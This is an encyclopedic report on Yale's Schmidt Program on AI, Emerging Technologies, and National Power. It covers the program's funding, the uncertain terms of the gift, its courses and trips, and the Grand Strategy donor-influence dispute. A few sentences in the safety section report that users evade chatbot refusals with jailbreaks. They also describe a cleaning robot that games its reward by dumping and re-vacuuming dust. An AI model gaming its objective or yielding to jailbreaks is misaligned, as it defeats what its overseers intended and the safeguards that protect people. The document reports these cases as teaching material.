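# Yale's Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power: Its Founding and the Schmidt Gift

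## How the program was founded and paid for

The Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power is a teaching and research program on AI and world politics at Yale University. "National power" here means a state's overall capacity to get what it wants from others by military, economic, technological or diplomatic means. The program is part of the Yale Jackson School of Global Affairs, the university's professional school of international studies, and is named after its donors, former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy Schmidt. The school, then called the Jackson Institute for Global Affairs, accepted their gift of reportedly $15.3 million in December 2021.

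Few details of the gift are public, but its circumstances are easier to trace. Yale was turning an institute into a school and wanted donors to pay for the change, and Eric Schmidt had just finished three years chairing a federal commission on AI and national security.

### The Jackson Institute becomes a school

On April 3, 2009, Yale's president, Richard Levin, announced a $50 million gift from John and Susan Jackson to establish an institute for global affairs. John Jackson, a 1967 graduate of Yale College, had made his career in the pharmaceutical business. Levin's statement promised that the institute would teach students from all of the university's schools (NonProfit PRO, 2009). The institute opened in the fall of 2010.

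The Jacksons' money covered only part of the cost. Almost ten years later the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, obtained the gift agreement, the contract that sets out what the money is for and what the donor and university each owe. According to the newspaper's *Yale committed millions to Jackson in 2009*, the university had agreed to dedicate $24 million of its existing endowment to the institute and to raise another $10 million for new professorships. It would also hand over an operating budget of $2.4 million a year, along with the staff who supported a master's program in international relations and an undergraduate major. Levin's announcement had mentioned none of these commitments. The newspaper also had a 2015 email in which a deputy provost, J. Lloyd Suttle, listed three kinds of support the institute was receiving on top of the $2.4 million, totaling $356,000 for that fiscal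 year. The announced sum for the Schmidt gift may likewise leave out a large contribution by Yale itself.

In November 2018 a committee under the economist Judith Chevalier recommended that Yale make the institute a professional school and pay all of the additional cost with gifts. The provost, Benjamin Polak, thought gifts could cover it. Some of the faculty were wary. At a Faculty of Arts and Sciences Senate meeting that December, the economist John Geanakoplos warned against new activities that were "donor-driven but not fully funded in perpetuity", the Yale Daily News reported from the minutes. The worry had a precedent in Yale's School of Management, which dates from 1976. The school lost money in its early years and had to repay the university out of its own endowment in the mid-1980s.

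Levin's successor, Peter Salovey, announced in April 2019 that the institute would become a school by 2022. Yale then had a new school to finance and a recommendation that donors finance it. The Schmidts' $15.3 million gift in December 2021 fits those circumstances well, but the link is an inference, because none of the available sources describes how the Schmidts and Yale reached an agreement or who approached whom.

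According to Security Magazine's *Yale to launch new International Leadership Center (ILC)* (2021), the Jackson Institute was preparing in May 2021, seven months before the Schmidts' gift, to open a center for rising leaders and take in International Security Studies (ISS). ISS was Yale's body for research and teaching on security and strategy. The leadership center was due to open on July 1, but the article gave no date for the ISS move. Yale later ran the Schmidt Program under ISS. When the gift arrived, the institute already had, or was about to have, a group that worked on the program's subject.

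The Jackson School opened in the fall of 2022, the first professional school Yale had created since the School of Management. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* reported a daylong dedication in its November/December 2022 issue and the first graduating class in the summer of 2023.

### The donors and their interest in AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise Congress and the president on AI in national security and defense. Eric Schmidt chaired it throughout. Its fifteen members included former officials and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. It concluded that the United States was drastically underprepared for the age of AI, according to NBC San Diego, and warned that China could soon overtake the country.

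The remedies went well beyond weapons. The commissioners wanted federal spending on AI research outside defense to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. They also asked for many more undergraduate scholarships and graduate fellowships in AI, and for a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university whose students would receive a subsidized education in return for a period of work in government. A Yale program that teaches future officials about AI would serve a similar purpose on a far smaller scale, although neither Yale nor the Schmidts appear to have presented it as a response to the commission's report.

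The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit created to recommend how the United States could stay competitive as AI and other emerging technologies changed its security, economy and society. Much of the commission's leadership moved to SCSP, including its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who joined the board, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who became chief executive. SCSP was modeled on Nelson Rockefeller's Special Studies Project of 1956, which Henry Kissinger had led before he became secretary of state. Kissinger endorsed SCSP and compared the two historical moments.

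Schmidt gave his reasons in the launch announcement by the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021). Federal research money had paid for part of his graduate work in computer science. In about 2016 Ash Carter, the secretary of defense, had asked him to serve on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and his work on the commission followed. He said both posts had convinced him that the country had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". This is the clearest statement of his thinking from the months just before the Yale gift, but it is about the project, and he did not mention Yale.

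Kissinger and Schmidt also wrote a book with Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, called *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021). In its letter to supporters at the end of that year, Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropic venture that the Schmidts had founded in 2017, described the book as an inquiry into what it means to be human in a world of artificial intelligence. The letter's next paragraph presented the Yale program as support for research and learning on AI's effects on society. It did not mention the NSCAI or the SCSP. Two months later, in a different announcement, Schmidt Futures listed the Yale program directly after the SCSP among the couple's efforts to support AI research. Neither placement, next to the book or next to the competitiveness project, is strong evidence of the donors' motive.

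### The sum and the date

The figure of $15.3 million comes from *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex*, an opinion article in *Fortune* by the AI ethicist Wendell Wallach (2022). He wrote that he had read in December that Yale had accepted the money, and that it went to the Jackson Institute to establish the program. General searches have found no second source for the sum, though the philanthropy trade press may have one.

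Wallach opposed the gift, so his figure calls for some caution, but there are fair reasons to accept it. He had been an affiliated scholar at Yale since 2001 and had discussed the gift with Ted Wittenstein, the executive director of ISS. The exact figure of $15.3 million also seems to come from an announcement, since a guess would more likely have been rounded. The donors' statements don't contradict him, but they omit the sum. This is a little unusual, because in the same year-end letter Schmidt Futures reported the couple's $150 million gift to the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center, and their wider $1 billion commitment to supporting talented people.

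Wallach first attributed the money to Eric Schmidt, but later in the same article to Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Schmidt Futures credited the couple on both occasions, and that is the better description.

Sources give different starting dates for the program because they date different events. According to Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts "established" the program in December, meaning December 2021, when Yale accepted the gift. In its year-end letter, Schmidt Futures described a program "beginning in fall 2022", when its activity was due to start. The host's name also varies because the Jackson Institute became the Jackson School in fall 2022. Documents from the winter of the gift use the old name, while later ones, such as Yale Alumni Magazine's 2025 article *Schmidt students help craft AI policy for Connecticut*, use the new one. In short, the Schmidts funded the program in 2021 for a start in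 fall 2022. "Funded" is safer than "endowed", since nobody has shown that the money is an endowment.

Some writers, including the staff of Schmidt Futures in their 2021 letter, use the singular "Emerging Technology" in the program's name, so a search for one form can miss the other.

### Which Schmidt entity paid

The Schmidts give money through several organizations, and the available sources do not identify which one paid Yale. The obvious candidate is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation with about $1.7 billion in assets at the end of 2021. Eric Schmidt was its president, and the SCSP operated inside it, at a cost of about $2 million that year. Private foundations in the United States must list their grants in a yearly tax return, so it is easy to check whether this one paid Yale.

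The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers the calendar year 2021, has three entries for Yale. One is $50,000 for a global student competition held in 2020, and the other two are payments of $25,000 each toward individual students' tuition and related expenses. None is connected with the Schmidt Program. Yale is also not on the return's separate list of grants approved but not yet paid, which total $1,765,000. The foundation's grants for the year came to $35.7 million, and the largest single entry was $5 million, so no broader entry could include a payment of $15.3 million.

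This rules out a payment from the fund in 2021, but little else. The return also omits the Broad Institute, although the Schmidts' $150 million gift to it dates from the same year. Evidently the couple's largest gifts did not have to pass through this foundation, or did not pass through it at once. The fund's giving also grew quickly afterward. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a page of figures from the foundation's returns, shows charitable disbursements of about $60 million in 2021, $160 million in 2022 and $316 million in 2024. The fund could still have paid Yale in one of the later years, perhaps in installments once the program had begun.

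The grant could also have come from the Schmidt Family Foundation, whose president is Wendy Schmidt and which has about $1.8 billion in assets, according to ProPublica. Or the couple could have given the money personally, in which case it would not appear on any foundation's tax return. Wallach and Schmidt Futures name people and never a foundation, but this is only weak evidence of a personal gift, because writers often describe foundation grants that way.

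### Endowment or fixed term

A program's yearly budget from a gift depends on both the size of the gift and how the university may spend it. A university invests the principal of an endowment and spends a small share of its value each year, in principle forever, whereas it can spend the principal of an expendable gift, usually over a fixed number of years. The available sources do not show which kind Yale received, and the gift agreement, which would specify this, does not appear to be public.

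The calculation below uses hypothetical terms, not the gift's actual terms, to show how much depends on the answer.

- If Yale endowed the whole $15.3 million and paid out 5 percent a year, the program would receive about $765,000 a year.
- If Yale spent the whole sum evenly over five years, the program would receive about $3.06 million a year and then need new money.

If the gift was endowed, the program could pay for a small staff and some visitors and events indefinitely. If it was to be spent over five years, the annual budget would be four times as large, but a term that began in the fall of 2022 would end in 2027. Mixed arrangements are also common, with part of a gift endowed and part available for immediate use, and would fall between the two.

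Yale transferred a $2.4 million operating budget to the Jackson Institute under the 2009 agreement, and that money supported a master's program and an undergraduate major. Without adjusting for inflation, the Schmidt gift would yield somewhat more than that each year under the five-year assumption and about a third of it under the endowment assumption.

Because the Schmidt agreement has not been published, it is also unclear whether Yale promised money, staff or professorships of its own, as it did for the Jacksons, and whether the donors kept any say over appointments or activities. The Jackson agreement became public only because student reporters obtained a copy, so the lack of a published Schmidt agreement does not in itself suggest anything unusual.

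### The gift beside other gifts

The Schmidt gift of $15.3 million was a little under a third of the $50 million the Jacksons gave to found the institute, and the gap is wider in real terms because the Jacksons gave twelve years earlier. The Schmidt gift was still large for its purpose, since it paid for one program on one subject rather than an entire institute.

The Yale gift was modest by the standards of the Schmidts' giving. In February 2022 they committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, a fellowship program for researchers working on hard problems that affect whether AI benefits society. At an average of $25 million a year, the entire Yale gift would have funded AI2050 for about seven months. The first AI2050 fellows included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Percy Liang of Stanford.

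AI2050 spreads its money over many researchers in many countries, whereas the Yale gift went to a single institution. In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences, which by then made the AI2050 awards, named 25 new fellows who would share up to $12 million, an average of at most $480,000 each (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Yale's program received more than all 25 fellows combined.

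## What the program is for, where it sits and what it does

Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' own organization, described the program's purpose twice. In the December 2021 letter, it wrote that the couple wanted to advance "multidisciplinary research and learning on the impact of AI on society". Two months later, in the AI2050 announcement, it gave the aim as encouraging "the study of AI through an interdisciplinary lens". Both phrases would cover almost any university work on AI outside pure computer science, and neither mentions states, security or rivalry, which most people would expect from the program's name.

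"National power" is a term from international relations, and AI could add to a state's power. An army can use AI to find targets, an intelligence agency to sort intercepted messages, and a government to flood another country with propaganda. Economic growth from AI could also add to a state's power, since a richer state can afford more of everything else. A program on AI and national power has to study which states gain and which fall behind, whereas a program on AI's effect on society could study only schools and hospitals. Wallach objected to both the name and the gift.

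Ted Wittenstein, the program's director, explains its purpose mostly in terms of students. In The Politic's *Global Challenges, Global Solutions*, an undated interview probably from 2023, he said the program aims to give policy students some technical fluency and to show technical students why their research matters to world affairs. Wittenstein himself was a science-minded Yale undergraduate at the time of the September 11 attacks, and afterward found his technical background useful for analyzing nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

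These accounts are compatible, but Wittenstein's is the best guide to what the program does, because most of its documented activity is teaching.

### The program's place at Yale

Within the Jackson School, International Security Studies (ISS) ran the Schmidt Program in 2023 and early 2024. In a notice of a talk by Wittenstein, Yale Center Beijing (2023), the university's outpost in China, named three of the programs that he helped oversee as head of ISS:

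- the Schmidt Program
- the Johnson Center for the Study of American Diplomacy, which works on diplomatic history
- the Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy, a selective year-long course on statecraft, whose director had resigned in 2021 over donor influence

The historian Odd Arne Westad described the program more fully on a visit to Taiwan, where he and Wittenstein brought a group of Yale students and faculty to meet Audrey Tang, the minister of digital affairs, on March 13, 2024. The ministry's transcript of the meeting is titled *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, and the date comes from *Background Information*, the ministry's list of such meetings. Westad told Tang that ISS was the organization behind the visit and that its work ranged from African security to the Grand Strategy program, which mainly teaches undergraduates. He called the AI program one of the most active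 parts of ISS and said that it was drawing more and more students and faculty. He gave no numbers, and a guest introducing his colleagues to a minister would naturally speak well of them. He spoke for ISS as a whole and named Wittenstein as the head of the AI program.

Wittenstein holds several other posts, which makes it hard to separate the program from his other work. The Politic identifies him as executive director of the Johnson Center and reports that he oversees ISS. According to Yale Center Beijing, he also co-directed the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, lectured at Yale Law School and was a visiting fellow at the law school's Center for Global Legal Challenges. An AI event featuring him might belong to the Schmidt Program, ISS, the forum or the law school. Before returning to Yale, he worked at the Defense Department, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence,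 and for the commission that examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

It is not clear whether ISS still oversees the program in 2026. The latest dated confirmation is Westad's remarks in March 2024. Wikiwand's *Yale Jackson School of Global Affairs*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists the school's programs as of 2024 and includes the Schmidt Program and the Johnson Center but not ISS. This is weak evidence of a change, because the list also omits the Grand Strategy program, which was running in 2025. In spring 2025, Yale Alumni Magazine's news column *Jackson school of global affairs* called the Schmidt Program the Jackson School's, without mentioning ISS. The September/October 2026 column, which reported on Westad's new book about the rising risk of great-power war, didn't mention ISS either. Short news items have little reason to name an intermediate layer of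 administration, so Yale may have kept the arrangement or quietly dropped it.

### Courses

Wittenstein teaches a two-term seminar that shares the program's name, "Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power". It meets weekly for almost two hours, with guest scholars and practitioners from across the university. Yale's undated course listing describes its subject as the potential of AI to "alter the fundamental building blocks of world order". This description is much closer to the program's name than to the donors' wording.

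After an introduction to AI and current research problems, the seminar covers seven areas: lethal autonomous weapons; disinformation and democracy; competition between the United States and China; AI ethics and safety; AI governance; nanotechnology and quantum computing; and the development of outer space. The last two are presumably the "emerging technologies" in the title. Yale's spring listing repeats the same seven areas, so it is unclear how Wittenstein divides them over the year or how much time each receives. Graduate students at the Jackson School take the course, which appears in the student profiles in the school's admissions brochure, *Yale University, Jackson School of Global Affairs, graduate admissions viewbook*.

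One early topic is how to define AI. Wittenstein told The Politic that nobody can, because a computer scientist, a cognitive scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer would each answer differently. His class considers the two words separately. It asks whether the result would be artificial if biologists learned to program human cells as computers, and why human ability should be the yardstick for a machine's intelligence. His example was a machine that could beat a person at a complex game but could not do first-grade math. Later models have made that example out of date, though the question about the yardstick remains. He roughly described AI as highly sophisticated information processing "towards the frontier of autonomy", a phrase that also appears in the course listing. The definition matters to future officials because anyone who drafts a law or treaty on AI must decide which systems it covers.

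Wittenstein also teaches a graduate course with the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum, which the Jackson School and the computer science department offer jointly. It deals with "socio-technical" problems, meaning problems that better technology cannot solve without legal, political or cultural change. The examples in the Yale University listing are cyber espionage, disinformation, ransomware and the theft of intellectual property. Some knowledge of cryptography, networks and databases is helpful but not required, and it is meant to prepare students quickly for research. The course closely resembles the exchange between technical and policy students that Wittenstein describes as the Schmidt Program's purpose. However, the listing does not connect the course to the program, and it is unknown whether the Schmidts' money pays for any of it.

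### The ethics workshop

The program's longest-running documented partnership is with Yale's Digital Ethics Center, which the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi founded in 2023 after moving from Oxford. The center studies the governance of digital technology and its ethical, legal and social effects. It began with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, according to the student newspaper's *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. In its first year, the center held a weekly workshop with ISS and the Schmidt Program. One session covered the ethical challenges of AI, and another covered how to develop an ethical evaluation. Wittenstein told the newspaper that participants came from the Jackson School, the law school, the computer science department and Yale College.

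He also said the program was interested in Floridi, a philosopher, because Floridi's work offered a useful framework for thinking about military and surveillance uses of AI and about technological competition between the United States and China. Floridi's interests are wider, and at the time his center was studying chips for neural interfaces and national control of digital infrastructure.

The workshop returned in the fall of 2024 with ten 75-minute Monday sessions, according to Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024). The Schmidt Program co-sponsored the sessions and Floridi led them. They were open to anyone at Yale, from first-year students to faculty, and covered the nature and ethics of AI, digital sovereignty, and the links between environmental and digital questions. At the first session, Floridi spent as much time on philosophy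 as on technology and argued that abstract subjects that are hard to define require painstaking precision. The newspaper interviewed a first-year student, a junior and a visiting scholar from the law school's Paul Tsai China Center afterward. The workshop was clearly introductory teaching for a general audience, and Floridi's Digital Ethics Center did most of the work of running it.

### Travel and student work

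The visit to Tang was the second half of a longer trip. Most of the group had just spent several days in Beijing, where they discussed AI and cyber issues with Chinese students, mainly from Renmin University. Westad told Tang that it was useful to see Taiwan right afterward because its society and its approach to these issues were very different. The faculty on the trip included Andrew Makridis, who had recently retired after 38 years in government, and David Rank, who had been an American diplomat for about 30 years. The students included undergraduates in computer science, statistics and global affairs and master's students in public policy, which is the mix Wittenstein says he wants.

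The conversation in Taiwan, two months after the island's presidential election, was mostly about disinformation. Tang explained "prebunking", in which officials warn the public about a type of manipulation before it arrives so that they don't have to rebut each false claim later. The students asked about Chinese deepfakes, open-source AI, how the Chinese government would regulate AI, and what to do about politicians who profit from polarization. Westad asked whether a government's measures against disinformation might narrow what people see. Tang accepted that the temptation existed and said Taiwan had resisted ordering content taken down.

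In January 2025 Wittenstein took a class to California. Yale SF's *Tech & Global Affairs* (2024), an invitation from the university's alumni club in San Francisco, advertised an evening with the program's faculty and students on January 9. The class was to visit "a range of frontier AI and tech companies" in San Francisco and Silicon Valley and discuss what AI means for statecraft. The invitation does not name the companies, but it shows that the program's students met firms building the technology as well as officials and academics who study it.

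That same month, two of the program's students worked on AI policy for Connecticut. They were Dan Kent, a master's student at the Jackson School, and Delia Reyes, an MBA student at the School of Management. Both belonged to the Yale AI Policy Student Team, part of the School of Management's Chief Executive Leadership Institute. Over several weeks, the team surveyed existing AI regulation and wrote recommendations for Connecticut's legislators, who were drafting their own rules, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. The column's headline credited "Schmidt students", but the institute ran the project, and the Schmidt Program's known contribution was these two students.

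This was also the only headline about the program in the Yale Alumni Magazine's index of Jackson School news from late 2022 to the spring of 2026. The Grand Strategy program had three headlines. It took 22 students for 2025 from more than 170 applicants, but no such admissions figures have turned up for the Schmidt Program.

The available sources describe the program's teaching and events but name no publication, research project or research fellow, although Schmidt Futures had put research first when it described the program's purpose. They contain no news of the program's activities after the spring of 2025. Student newspapers and alumni magazines tend to cover events and people more than papers, so the program may have produced research that they did not report.

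### How far AI safety features

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Wittenstein's interview with The Politic was mainly about misuse. He called AI a "value neutral tool" and placed responsibility on the people who build and use it. He saw disinformation as the most immediate danger, because language models can write large amounts of convincing text and tailor it to a person's social media profile.

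His next concern was autonomous weapons. He said that in theory they might tell soldiers from civilians better than humans can, and so reduce unintended deaths, but that other countries might not care about that, or might deliberately target a school or hospital. He was also skeptical of the reassurance that a human still makes the final decision. He said the human's presence may not matter if that person is relying on AI analysis of images, faces, voices and locations, with no time to question it.

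He also said that users can get around chatbots' training to refuse illegal or hateful requests without much difficulty, using "jailbreaks". He thought ethical rules were only as good as the engineering that protects them. The day before, a visitor from Microsoft had spoken on campus about red teaming, in which researchers attack their own company's AI to find its weaknesses. Wittenstein pointed out that the findings can also help attackers, and that one country cannot easily tell whether another is doing such research for defense or offense. He thought this ambiguity made the international system more volatile.

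In all of these cases the harm begins with a hostile person or government, or with a human who has stopped checking the machine. Alignment research addresses a different problem, that a system may pursue the wrong goal even when everyone involved means well. Wittenstein knew about this problem before the program began. In the spring of 2022 he moderated a panel on technical safety at the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, which the Jackson Institute and the law school jointly ran. Andi Peng, a doctoral student at MIT, described a cleaning robot trained to maximize the dust it vacuumed. The robot dumped its dust on the floor and vacuumed it up again. On the next panel the writer Brian Christian argued that the alignment problem gets worse as models become more powerful, as reported in Yale Daily News' *Yale Cyber Leadership Forum hosts discussion on AI ethics and safety* (2022).

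The forum was not a Schmidt Program event, but the program's seminar takes up the same question. One question in the course listing is how people can build AI systems that are "reliable, transparent, safe, scalable, and aligned with human values", and one of the seven areas is ethics and safety. Students also heard about alignment in Taiwan, where Tang told them that as it becomes easier to fit a model to a community's values, it becomes just as easy to fit one to abusive purposes. So the program teaches some AI safety, with more attention to what people and states might do with AI than to what AI might do by itself. Nothing in the available sources suggests that it does technical safety research.

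### The Blue Center and Yale's wider AI plan

The Jackson School also houses the Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment, which opened in 2024 and is easy to confuse with the Schmidt Program. It has its own executive director, Phil Kaplan, and a partnership with the Munich Security Conference. Its best-documented research is an index of disruptions in critical supply chains. A team of economists led by Aleh Tsyvinski applied machine learning to hundreds of millions of records to produce it. Yale Alumni Magazine reported in 2025 that the index is only about two weeks behind events. The project used AI as a research tool, whereas the Schmidt Program studies AI itself.

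The two overlap in teaching. For fall 2025, the Blue Center appointed Timothy Haugh, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, to lead a small seminar on intelligence and the cyber domain, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. Wittenstein teaches both subjects. The center seems to work more directly with governments. At the 2026 Munich conference, it and a NATO special operations command held a private session for senior defense and intelligence leaders on Russian "grey-zone" activity, hostile acts that stop short of open war (Yale Alumni Magazine).

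The Schmidt Program is separate from Yale's university-wide AI plan of 2024, which, at $150 million, is about ten times the size of the Schmidt gift. Yale had accepted the Schmidts' money two years before the provost, Scott Strobel, assembled the task force that led to the plan in January 2024. The task force, made up of faculty and senior leaders, repeatedly heard that people wanted access to AI tools and computing power. In Yale Daily News' *Yale's next AI priorities center on ethics and wider access, says Provost* (2025), Strobel promised a "substantial commitment" to buying GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, for faculty and students. He also wanted the university to work out its position in the ethics of AI, where it could draw on Floridi's center and perhaps on the Schmidt Program.

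## The dispute over donor influence

In March 2021, nine months before Yale accepted the Schmidts' money, the historian Beverly Gage resigned as director of the Grand Strategy program, which was also part of ISS. She said that Yale had failed to protect the program from its donors. Her resignation led to a review of Yale's gift rules. The review had just begun when Wendell Wallach attacked the Schmidt gift in *Fortune*.

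### The Grand Strategy resignation

Nicholas Brady, a former treasury secretary, and Charles Johnson, a businessman, gave $17.5 million in 2006 to endow Grand Strategy, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement*. That is slightly more than the Schmidt gift, without adjusting for inflation. Johnson had also made the largest donation in Yale's history, so the university had reasons well beyond one course to keep him happy.

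For years the two donors did not interfere with the teaching. Gage added domestic policy and social movements to a course that had focused on great-power diplomacy. In November 2020, Bryan Garsten, a political scientist who taught in the program, published an essay in the *New York Times* on how to protect the country from the next Donald Trump. Brady wrote to another lecturer that this was "not what Charlie Johnson and I signed up for". He also told Gage that she was not teaching the course the way Henry Kissinger would, and she replied that he was absolutely right.

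Brady could point to the 2006 gift agreement, which allowed for a "board of visitors", five outsiders who would advise on the appointment of practitioners (the former officials and other non-academics who help teach the course). Yale had never created the board. Gage accepted that the agreement provided for one, but she wanted members of varied politics, race and gender and threatened to resign if she didn't get them. In March 2021 Yale's president, Peter Salovey, announced a board that included Kissinger, George W. Bush's former national security adviser Stephen Hadley, and Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey. Gage resigned, effective that December. The *New York Times* first reported the story on September 30.

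Gage and the administration disagree about how much the donors decided. She says Yale accepted a list of names from Johnson. According to Yale Daily News' *After donor pressure, Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director*, Pericles Lewis, the vice provost for academic affairs, said the donors had strongly wanted Kissinger but had not picked the board's other members, and he denied that they had exerted undue influence. Lewis also said the board had influence only over practitioners, not the curriculum, but this distinction is thin because practitioners do some of the teaching.

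Salovey apologized on October 1, the day before Yale was to launch a fundraising campaign. He said he should have tried harder and was "genuinely sorry" that Gage had received more unsolicited input from donors than professors should have to accept. A few days later he told the Yale Daily News that academic freedom was "sacrosanct" and that Yale also had an obligation to keep its agreements with donors. A letter to the Yale Daily News (2021) quoted Brian Leiter, a professor at the University of Chicago, as replying that Yale's primary obligation was to avoid taking on legal duties that violate academic freedom. By that standard, Yale erred in 2006 by signing the agreement.

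Others thought Salovey should have returned the money. In a comment on the Yale Alumni Magazine article, a reader recalled that Salovey's predecessor, Richard Levin, had returned $20 million in 1995 to Lee Bass, who had wanted influence over appointments to a program on Western civilization.

Gage also said that special programs endowed separately from academic departments and the university's general funding were particularly vulnerable to pressure from donors. A department can usually survive losing one donor, but a program with a single benefactor may not. The Schmidt Program seems to be vulnerable in the same way, since it carries its donors' name and has no other known source of money.

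### Yale's new gift rules

The Faculty of Arts and Sciences Senate unanimously passed a resolution dated October 17, 2021, and released it on October 28. The senate asked for a faculty committee to review existing donor agreements, recommend policies to protect academic freedom and set up an appeals process. The Yale Daily News reported that Yale's general gift policy did not explicitly mention academic freedom at the time, although the web page for the new campaign did.

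The political scientist Steven Smith said he was suspicious of the exercise "until some proof is given of specific agreements that infringe on academic freedom", according to Yale Daily News' *How academic freedom might be protected, or not*. But such agreements are typically confidential, so few professors could provide that proof. Even Gage had only briefly seen part of the agreement that governed her program.

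Yale accepted the Schmidt gift that December, after the senate's resolution and before the university had acted on it. Salovey named the committee on February 4, 2022. The sociologist Julia Adams chaired it, and the other members were four professors and three administrators. None came from the senate, the law school or Gage's department, history. Salovey said the committee would not oversee individual gifts, according to the Yale Daily News article *Salovey unveils committee to assess Yale's gift policy*.

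The committee's May 2022 report recommended several ways for professors to object to a gift, including a complaint to a panel of at least three faculty experts and an anonymous report to the university hotline. It also recommended adopting a more explicit policy on academic freedom and adding wording to gift agreements to limit the donor's role. The committee did not review individual donations, so it did not examine the Schmidts' agreement.

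On September 9 Salovey promised to carry out many of the recommendations. Yale had added language to its gift policy and would train its fundraisers. It would also put a clause in "relevant gift agreements" giving faculty and staff, rather than donors, authority over all decisions about how to use a gift, according to Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols*. John Gaddis, a founder of Grand Strategy, called the response a "good start".

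By then the Schmidt gift was nine months old. It is unclear whether its agreement already contained such a clause or Yale added one later. David King, a consultant on major gifts with no connection to Yale, had told the student newspaper that universities rarely review or amend large agreements. But Yale's negotiators may have been unusually careful in the fall of 2021, with the faculty and the national press watching.

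No available source links the Schmidt gift to the Gage affair or shows that the Schmidts sought control over teaching or appointments. Kissinger was a member of the Grand Strategy board and Eric Schmidt's co-author, but he had no known role in the Schmidts' gift.

### Wallach's case against the gift

Wallach published his article on February 18, 2022, two weeks after Salovey named the committee, but did not mention it or Gage. He was criticizing his own university, where he was emeritus chair of technology and ethics studies at the Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He was also a fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs.

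Wallach drew on the Harvard strike of 1969, in which he had taken part as a graduate student. The strikers believed that the military-industrial complex, President Eisenhower's term for the alliance of the armed forces and arms makers, had captured the university. Wallach thought technology companies were now joining that alliance and bringing universities in with them. He argued that Schmidt has an interest in military AI and promotes rivalry with China, that the program's name shows the same outlook, and that critics inside such programs tend to lose their influence. He concluded that the gift was a significant step toward the capture of universities by technology money.

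### Schmidt's defense interests and China

Wallach wrote that Schmidt was "busily working to garner defense contracts" for Silicon Valley firms in which he had a stake. Wallach named no firms, but Schmidt co-founded a venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, that invested in companies that received multimillion-dollar federal contracts while he chaired the Defense Innovation Board and the NSCAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Innovation Endeavors also invested in Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI software.

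In October 2022, eight months after Wallach's article, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI startups during his time at the NSCAI, but it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that his financial disclosure for the commission ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and that the government withheld all of it from the public. The CNBC headline, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*, may therefore wrongly suggest that he hid his investments from everyone. The evidence supports Wallach's claim that Schmidt had a financial interest, but it is weaker for the claim that he was personally seeking contracts for these firms.

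Schmidt has since become a weapons maker himself. In July 2025, as chief executive of the drone company Swift Beat, he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defense minister. The company was to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Swift Beat is now called Perennial Autonomy, as The Insider's *General AI* (2026) explains.

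In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Perennial a contract worth up to $500 million for AI-enabled drones and interceptors. The contract ends after three years or when the Pentagon has spent the full amount. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that one of the products, the Merops interceptor, was developed for Ukraine to bring down Russia's Shahed attack drones, and that American forces were using it against Iran's. The Army secretary put the cost of a Merops at about $15,000, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed.

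These contracts cannot explain the gift to Yale, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which created the demand for Merops, began six days after Wallach's article appeared. The contracts do make Wallach's concern more concrete, since the program's seminar covers lethal autonomous weapons and its donor now sells AI-guided weapons. *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), the military's notice of the contract, says that troops keep the decision to use lethal force. Wittenstein had questioned that kind of assurance in his interview with The Politic.

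The claim about China is partly a matter of judgment. Wallach thought that the NSCAI's report and *The Age of AI* were "ratcheting up a new Cold War". A supporter of the report would say that the commission was describing a rivalry that already existed. Schmidt kept up his campaign for American competitiveness. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 he was still the chair and main funder of the SCSP, the commission's private successor.

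The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* describes personal and business ties that Schmidt pursued with Chinese AI while warning Americans about it. The watchdog's examples include a $17 million investment by his private foundation in 2019. The group presents these ties as hypocrisy, but they also suggest that not all of Schmidt's financial interests depended on hostility between the United States and China.

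### The program's name

Wallach said the choice of "National Power" over "International Cooperation", "International Security" or even "National Security" made the program's ideological orientation "quite clear". But scholars can study something without promoting it. Criminologists do not favor crime, and many historians of empire criticize it severely. A researcher who wants states to cooperate on AI also needs to know what power each stands to gain or lose, since a treaty that ignores this is unlikely to last.

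One of Wallach's preferred names, International Security Studies, was also already in use. The program was part of International Security Studies, so Yale could hardly have given both the same name.

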